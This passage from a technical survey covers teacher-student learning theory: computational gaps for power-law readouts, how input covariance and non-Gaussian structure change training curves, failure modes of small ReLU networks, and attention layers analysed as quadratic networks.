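The thresholds above describe what can be learned from the data in principle, but known algorithms often need far more data or time. *Statistical physics of deep learning* runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random weights on teachers with equal or four-valued readouts. The sampler quickly reaches the error of the universal phase, then stays there for a time that grows exponentially with $d$.

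Adam behaves similarly when the readouts are equal. For $\tanh(2u)$ it stops near the universal error. For ReLU it stops at about twice that value, which is the error of a single draw from the posterior restricted to unaligned students. Wider ReLU students do better because they act like an average of several such draws. Averaging $s$ draws gives $(s+1)/s$ times the universal error. A student with 500 neurons and a teacher with 100 acts like an average of five draws, so it should end at about 1.2 times the universal error, which matches the experiments. Extra width does not help the student get below the universal error in a reasonable time.

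An extension of GAMP-RIE to general activations attains the universal error in polynomial time, but by design it cannot find aligned solutions. *Statistical physics of deep learning* conjectures that no polynomial-time method does better for these teachers when $n\sim d^2$. For Gaussian readouts, training sometimes achieves less than the universal error, and the evidence for a barrier is inconclusive.

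Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that, for power-law readouts, Adam follows the same staircase with a higher threshold. If the two thresholds differ only by a constant factor, the exponents stay the same, as in their experiments. That condition is uncertain. They note that with a cubic activation and strong noise, finding one neuron is equivalent to a problem with a known gap between what is possible and what can be computed efficiently. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* estimates that, with equal readouts, the gap for one-pass training grows with $d$. Training a student at $d=200$ cannot establish whether the gap also grows with power-law readouts.

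For an even activation $\sigma$, let $\nu$ be the smallest power for which $\sigma(u)^\nu$ is correlated with $u^2-1$. If the activation has a quadratic part, $\nu=1$. For $\mathrm{He}_4(u)=u^4-6u^2+3$, $\nu=2$. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) introduces $\nu$ for a single neuron with noisy labels. When the signal-to-noise ratio per label, $r$, is small, detecting the neuron requires $n/d\sim1/r$ in principle, but known efficient algorithms need $n/d\sim r^{-\nu}$.

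The exponent appears because efficient algorithms look for a correlation between some function of the label and $u^2-1$. A neuron with a small readout $a$ has a small effect on the label, so we can expand any function of the label in powers of $a\,\sigma(u)$. The first power correlated with $u^2-1$ is $a^\nu\sigma(u)^\nu$, so the signal has strength $a^\nu$, and finding it requires $n/d\sim a^{-2\nu}$.

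For readouts that fall as $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, Defilippis and colleagues prove that approximate message passing finds the $k$-th neuron at $n\sim k^{2\beta\nu}d$, and that its error falls as

$$\left(\frac nd\right)^{-\left(1-\frac1{2\beta}\right)/\nu}$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\nu=2$, learning the tenth neuron takes on the order of $10{,}000\,d$ examples instead of $100\,d$, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They expect that the information-theoretic rates do not depend on $\nu$, but have not proved it. If they are right, the gap grows as a power of $k$.

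## Structured inputs, small networks and attention layers

The rotation argument for quadratic teachers requires inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction. Images and word embeddings don't meet this condition, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. With such inputs, the learning problem depends on both the teacher's eigenvalues and the input directions they belong to.

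### Inputs with unequal variances

Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, so that $C=I$ is the case treated so far. Writing $x=C^{1/2}z$ with a standard Gaussian $z$ turns the centred teacher's output into

$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}[B^*(zz^\top-I)]}{\sqrt d},\qquad B^*=C^{1/2}S^*C^{1/2}$$

One can therefore absorb any covariance into the weight matrix, as Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) remark in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*. But the eigenvalues of $B^*$ depend on how the teacher's directions line up with those of the data. For example, if two inputs have variances 1.6 and 0.4 and the teacher has $S^*=2vv^\top$ for a unit vector $v$, the only nonzero eigenvalue of $B^*$ is $2v^\top Cv$. It is 3.2 if $v$ points along the first input, 0.8 if it points along the second, and 2 if it lies halfway between them. The eigenvalues of $S^*$ are 2 and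 0 in all three cases, but the label variance differs by a factor of up to 16.

If $C$ is known, the inputs can be rescaled to equal variance before training. The results for trained students then apply with the spectrum of $B^*$ in place of that of $S^*$. If the teacher's eigenvalues fall as $k^{-\gamma}$ and the input variances fall as $k^{-\zeta}$ along the same directions, the eigenvalues of $B^*$ fall as $k^{-(\gamma+\zeta)}$. For $\gamma=\zeta=1$, the error then falls as $(n/d)^{-3/4}$ instead of $(n/d)^{-1/2}$. If the variances instead rise as fast as the teacher's eigenvalues fall, all eigenvalues of $B^*$ are equal and no direction emerges before the others. The Bayes-optimal formula doesn't carry over as directly, because $C$ also provides information about which directions of $B^*$ are likely to be strong.

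Ordinary training uses the raw inputs, so the weight decay also depends on the alignment. With $B=C^{1/2}SC^{1/2}$, the penalty is $\mathrm{Tr}\,S=\mathrm{Tr}[C^{-1}B]$. In the example, one unit of $B$ adds 0.625 to the penalty along the first input and 2.5 along the second. In the noisy matrix that describes the trained student, the uniform cut $\tau I$ becomes $\tau C^{-1}$, which removes input directions with low variance first. Even the spectrum of $B^*$ is then not enough to predict the error.

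*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) varies the alignment between the target and the input covariance in two-layer linear networks. All input directions have the same variance except one, the spike, which has more. The error relative to the label variance is lowest when the spike is large and the target points along it. When the target is orthogonal to the spike, the extra variance brings no benefit. Simulations with small initial weights closely matched these predictions.

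### When the data have a power law and the teacher does not

In Worschech and Rosenow (2025), *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, the teacher's weights are random and favour no direction. The input variances $c_k$ fall as $k^{-\zeta}$ with $\zeta>1$, scaled so that they add up to $d$. The student sees each example once, and the labels carry no noise. For a linear activation, a small learning rate $\eta$ and small initial weights, half the mean squared error after $n=td$ examples is

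$$E(t)=\frac1{2d}\sum_{k=1}^dc_k\,e^{-2\eta c_kt}$$

Each direction has its own rate, proportional to its variance. By time $t$ the student has learned about $t^{1/\zeta}$ directions, and the variance of the remaining ones gives

$$E\sim\left(\frac nd\right)^{-1+1/\zeta}$$

The quadratic student with noisy labels and a power-law teacher has the same rate, with $2\gamma$ in place of $\zeta$. There, the rate comes from label noise, which hides the teacher's weak directions until there are enough examples, whereas here it comes from directions with little variance, which produce small gradients and train slowly. Once the student has learned even the weakest direction, the power-law decay ends and the error falls exponentially.

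For $\zeta=2$, halving the error takes four times as much data. Worschech and Rosenow also trained a linear student on the small images of the CIFAR-5m dataset, labelled by a teacher, and estimated $\zeta\approx1.3$ for them, which means that halving the error takes about 20 times as much data.

With the erf activation and a student as wide as the teacher, unequal input variances speed up the start of training and slow down its end. When all variances are equal, the student spends a long time on a plateau where each of its neurons resembles all the teacher's neurons equally. If the inputs have $L$ distinct variances following the power law, the time scale for leaving the plateau is about $m^{*2}/(\eta L)$ when $m^*$ and $L$ are large. This is because the escape rate grows with the mean of the squared variances, which increases with $L$ even though the total variance is fixed. With two neurons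 and 1,024 inputs, the plateau disappeared as Worschech and Rosenow raised $L$ from 1 to 64. The student's final approach to the teacher, which is exponential for equal variances, became a power law with the same exponent as in the linear network. ReLU students also gave this exponent, but training their readout weights as well improved the exponent.

Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, combine a power law in the inputs with one in the teacher. They study a very wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs, trained on unlimited data. The input variances $c_k$ fall as $k^{-\zeta}$ and the teacher's strengths $\theta_k$ as $k^{-\gamma}$, and both belong to the same directions by assumption. The quantity of interest is the covariance of the hidden layer's activity, whose eigenvalues go through up to four stages:

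| State of direction $k$ | Eigenvalue proportional to | Exponent | For $\zeta=1$, $\gamma=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial weights dominate | $c_k$ | $\zeta$ | 1 |
| early in learning | $c_k^3\theta_k^2$ | $3\zeta+2\gamma$ | 4 |
| learned, mainly by the first layer | $c_k\theta_k^2$ | $\zeta+2\gamma$ | 2 |
| learned by both layers | $c_k\theta_k$ | $\zeta+\gamma$ | 1.5 |

The steep second stage arises because learning a direction takes longer when its variance is low and the teacher's strength along it is small. The third stage appears only if the second layer starts with much larger weights than the first. In the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, the exponent stays at $\zeta$ throughout. Nonlinear networks trained on the same kind of data showed similar changes.

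Here the inputs alone produce a heavy tail in the student's spectrum before any training, whereas in the quadratic model with equal input variances the tail can come only from the teacher. The exponent measured in a trained network thus depends on the data, the task and the stage of training. An exponent of 2, for example, could come from either $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$ in the third stage or $\zeta=2$ in a network that has learned nothing.

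### Non-Gaussian inputs with matching spectra

Equal variances are not enough either. Yang constructs pairs of learning problems with the same quadratic teacher, the same initial weights and inputs of covariance $I$. In each problem, every pair of coordinates has the same distribution as under Gaussian inputs. The two input distributions differ from the Gaussian, and from each other, only in how three or more coordinates vary together.

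To see how this affects training, consider the map that turns the student's error into its gradient:

$$H(E)=\mathbb{E}\big[A(x)\,\mathrm{Tr}[A(x)E]\big],\qquad A(x)=\frac{xx^\top-I}{\sqrt2}$$

For Gaussian inputs, $H(E)=E$. In general, $H$ depends on the fourth moments of the inputs and has its own eigenvalues, which are unrelated to those of the teacher. Yang's two distributions give maps $H$ with identical eigenvalues, and the teacher and the initial error have identical components along the corresponding modes. A theory that predicts learning from the spectrum of $H$ and its alignment with the task would therefore predict the same curve for both distributions.

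The curves nevertheless differ, because gradient descent acts on the weights $W$. In suitable units, the feature matrix follows

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-2(GS+SG),\qquad G=H(S-S^*)$$

and the products $GS$ and $SG$ depend on more than the spectrum. Yang builds the dependence between coordinates as a graph with two loops of length $r\ge3$ that share one point. Each edge carries a positive or negative weight. In one distribution the product of the signs around the first loop is positive and around the second negative, and in the other distribution it is the reverse. Exchanging the loops leaves the spectrum unchanged. The teacher, however, treats the loops differently, and training reveals the difference only after the matrix products have gone all the way around a loop. If $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the dependence, the two loss curves therefore differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon^r$. Training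 the entries of $S$ directly involves no such products and gives identical curves.

The smallest example has eight input coordinates and $r=3$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it takes about $\varepsilon^{-2r}$, or a million, noisy measurements of the loss to tell the two problems apart. Measuring gradients at suitably chosen new starting weights reduces this to about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, or a hundred. Both counts ignore constant factors.

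The result shows that it is not enough for the inputs to match a Gaussian in covariance, or even in the joint distribution of every pair of coordinates. For these diagonal teachers and initial weights, having every three coordinates jointly Gaussian would be enough to restore the Gaussian curve. Yang proves the result for a fixed dimension and unlimited data, with constants that depend on the dimension, so it does not show that the limiting errors at $n\sim d^2$ change for ordinary non-Gaussian data.

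Conversely, Yang proves that for Gaussian inputs, one exact loss curve is enough to recover the teacher's eigenvalues. Late in training, the loss is a sum of decaying exponentials whose rates are four times sums of eigenvalues. For example, a teacher with eigenvalues 1 and $\sqrt2$ produces the rates 8, $8\sqrt2$, $4+4\sqrt2$, 12 and so on. The full list of rates determines the eigenvalues if no nontrivial integer combination of the eigenvalues is zero and the initial weights excite every direction. In numerical checks, the reconstruction was extremely sensitive to errors in the curve, so it is not a practical way to measure a spectrum.

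### Small networks that get stuck

In small networks with kinked activations, the arrangement of the teacher's neurons affects whether training succeeds. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Kai Sandbrink and colleagues measure learnability as the share of training runs, from different random starts, that reach the global minimum, which in practice means a loss below $10^{-18}$. Each student trains on 10,000 Gaussian inputs without label noise, so data are not the limiting factor.

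They draw ReLU teachers, whose neurons may have biases, from three distributions:

- **Maximally dissimilar.** The weight vectors point in directions as different as possible. Half of the readouts are $+1$ and half are $-1$.
- **Standard.** The weights are independent Gaussians, the readouts have random signs, and the biases are zero. Most teacher-student theory uses teachers of this kind.
- **Minimally dissimilar.** All weight vectors lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction and all readouts are $+1$, so the neurons differ mainly in their biases, which are evenly spaced between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

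The teachers had 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons with two inputs, or four neurons with 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs. Sandbrink and colleagues drew 10 teachers for each combination and trained 50 students on each. In almost every setting, students with as many neurons as their teacher succeeded most often on maximally dissimilar teachers and least often on minimally dissimilar ones. Students succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons and more often when there were more inputs. Softplus and tanh networks gave similar results.

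Failed runs ended in one of two kinds of bad minimum. In an out-of-bounds minimum, the kink of at least one student neuron lies outside the data. That neuron is either inactive on every input and receives no gradient, or active on every input and acts as a linear function. In an interior minimum, all the kinks lie within the data, but the neurons have settled in the wrong arrangement. For example, two student neurons may match the same teacher neuron and leave another unmatched. Students of maximally dissimilar teachers ended in out-of-bounds minima less often and in interior minima more often.

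Success depends on both the directions of the teacher neurons and the signs of their readouts. Giving dissimilar neurons equal signs, or similar neurons mixed signs, raised the success rate only slightly above that of minimally dissimilar teachers. Teachers with equal signs mostly drove student neurons out of bounds, while mixed signs mostly led to interior minima. Dissimilar teachers are easier to learn partly because a random student starts closer to them. For two teacher neurons at an angle $\theta$ in the plane, the expected overlap with two random student neurons, under the best pairing, is proportional to $\sin(\theta/2)$. This initial overlap predicted better than chance which runs would succeed and which would end out of bounds, but it did not predict interior minima.

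A neuron whose readout has the wrong sign tends to turn away from the teacher's neuron and move its kink out of the data before the sign can change. In experiments with a single neuron, no student that started with the wrong sign matched the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate of the readouts and lowered that of the hidden neurons' biases by the same factor. This reduced out-of-bounds failures and so increased the success rate for all three distributions, while the opposite change lowered the success rate. Replacing gradient flow with Adam did not help.

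A wide quadratic student avoids these failures. Its activation $u^2$ has no kink, so no neuron can become inactive or linear on the whole dataset. Fixing all readouts at $+1$ prevents wrong signs. If $m\ge d$, the spare-neuron argument shows that interior minima cannot trap the student either.

Similarity between teacher neurons also makes learning harder in the quadratic network, but in a different way. Two teacher neurons of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ give $W^{*\top}W^*$ the eigenvalues $1+\cos\theta$ and $1-\cos\theta$. At 90 degrees both are 1, and at 22.5 degrees they are 1.92 and 0.08. In the second case, the weak direction takes about 25 times as long to learn as the strong one and is harder to detect when labels are noisy. The teacher's geometry therefore affects how much time and data learning takes, and the theory can predict this effect from the eigenvalues. In the small ReLU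 networks, the geometry affects the fraction of runs that succeed. The eigenvalues do not determine this fraction because they do not reflect the signs of the readouts or the positions of the kinks.

### Attention layers obey the same matrix theory

Attention layers, the main component of language models, take a sequence of vectors called tokens and replace each one with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from a score for every pair of tokens. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, define the scores for a sequence of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, each a standard Gaussian vector in dimension $d$, as

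$$h_{ab}=\frac{x_a^\top S^*x_b-\delta_{ab}\mathrm{Tr}\,S^*}{\sqrt d},\qquad S^*=\frac{W^{*\top}W^*}{\sqrt{m^*d}}$$

where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 for $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. A general attention layer uses two weight matrices, one for "queries" and one for "keys". Here both are $W^*$, which is what "tied" means. With a single token, the score is exactly the output of the quadratic network.

A softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

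$$y_{ab}=\frac{e^{bh_{ab}}}{\sum_{c=1}^Te^{bh_{ac}}}$$

Here the factor $b>0$ in the exponents sets how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The teacher's labels are these weights. For $T=2$ there are three different scores, $h_{11}$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{22}$. The first row of weights determines $h_{11}-h_{12}$ and the second determines $h_{22}-h_{12}$, so the student learns two numbers out of three. For any $T$, the softmax hides only a shift common to all scores, and each sequence supplies

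$$N_T=\frac{T(T+1)}2-1$$

linear measurements of $S^*$. This is 2 for two tokens, 5 for three and 54 for ten. Boncoraglio and colleagues find that the Bayes-optimal error in estimating $S^*$ equals that of the quadratic network with $N_T$ times as many examples. The recovery threshold is

$$\alpha_{\text{rec}}=\frac1{N_T}\Big(\kappa^*-\frac{\kappa^{*2}}2\Big)\quad\text{for }\kappa^*\le1$$

and $1/(2N_T)$ for wider teachers. The factor $b$ drops out as long as it is finite, because the student can undo the softmax. These formulas come from the replica method. In simulations with $d=100$, a matching message-passing algorithm attained the predicted error for two and three tokens.

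With an infinitely sharp softmax, each row of the label shows only which token has the highest score, as in a classification problem. For two tokens, the error is positive at every sample ratio $\alpha$ and falls roughly as $1/\alpha$. If the teacher is very narrow, the student learns nothing until it has about $0.56\,m^*d$ sequences, compared with $0.25\,m^*d$ for a finite $b$. The equivalence with the quadratic network thus depends on labels that reveal the numerical scores.

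Gradient training followed the same pattern as in quadratic networks. Adam from a single random start had a higher error than the optimum, while averaging the learned matrices over many starts brought the error close to the optimum. Both errors appeared to reach zero at the predicted threshold. Boncoraglio and colleagues say that this behaviour is still not understood. Their framework also covers several layers, but the student must then separate several feature matrices from noisy mixtures of them, and no general formula exists for this problem.

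### A link between spectrum and error in attention

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, analyse the student that ordinary training produces. It minimises the squared error plus weight decay, and the teacher adds Gaussian noise to the scores before the softmax. For a student with enough neurons, the learned matrix has the spectrum of

$$\hat S=\eta\,\big(S^*+s\,\xi-\tau I\big)_+$$

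This is the formula for the quadratic student with an overall factor $\eta$, which is now the rescaling that a nonlinear output produces, not a learning rate. Weight decay on $W$ again acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on $S$.

With vanishing weight decay, the recovery and interpolation thresholds are those of the quadratic network divided by $N_T$. For the teacher with 60 neurons in dimension 300 and noiseless labels, the numbers of examples are:

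| | Quadratic network | Attention, $T=2$ | Attention, $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal student recovers the teacher | 16,200 | 8,100 | 3,240 |
| Wide student recovers the teacher | 23,000 | 11,500 | 4,600 |
| Only one fit remains | 30,600 | 15,300 | 6,120 |

Boncoraglio and colleagues compared this student with one that trains the entries of $S$ directly under a penalty on their squares, as in ridge regression. They tuned both penalties. For two tokens and a teacher with $\kappa^*=0.05$, the student with weights $W$ had a clearly lower error at every sample size, although the other student can represent more functions. When the teacher is much narrower than the input, the student with weights $W$ needs on the order of $m^*d$ sequences instead of $d^2$.

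The connection between spectrum and error also carries over. For a power-law teacher, the learned spectrum again shows outliers and a noise bulk, the error has the same three parts as in the quadratic network, and the right weight decay gives the same rate. However, the error falls to a different value. Noise inside the scores leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and a student with weak weight decay that fits its noisy labels can level off at a higher error than one with more data. The mismatch between these two levels adds a fourth term to the error. Simulations with $\gamma=0.75$, $d=200$ and two tokens showed the predicted slopes of about $1/3$ under weak weight decay and $2/3$ under strong weight decay.

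The evidence for attention is weaker than for the quadratic network. Boncoraglio and colleagues only sketch a proof of their claims, and they conjecture that the results extend to power-law teachers. They checked a necessary stability condition numerically in every case they plotted. The test errors and spectra from training with Adam agreed with the formulas, including for a 75-neuron student in dimension 100. They describe the resemblance to the spectra of real transformers as qualitative. The model's tokens are independent Gaussians with equal variances, so the points above about unequal variances apply to attention too.

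In one-pass training, writing $S$ as a product of weights also affects whether a student starts to learn. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues compare three ways to train an attention matrix from a random start. With tied weights, the student's overlap with the teacher exceeds chance after about $d^2\log d$ examples, under a mild condition on the loss. Training the entries of $S$ directly can fail to beat chance with about this many examples if the loss is initially insensitive to the sign of the overlap. A random $S$ with eigenvalues of both signs has almost no overlap with the teacher, whereas two matrices without negative eigenvalues overlap from the start.

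Separate weights for queries and keys, $S=U^\top V$, fall between these cases. The average score shifts quickly at first, while the overlaps with the teacher change slowly. If the early shift breaks the symmetry between positive and negative overlaps, learning begins after about $d^2\log d$ examples. Otherwise, the student remains uninformed on that scale. With tied weights, the expected loss depends only on traces of products of two matrices, such as $\mathrm{Tr}[SS^*]$, but the training dynamics involve traces of ever longer products. Yang's two input distributions produce different curves through traces of this kind. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues prove that cutting off the list of products at a finite length gives an error that shrinks exponentially with that length.
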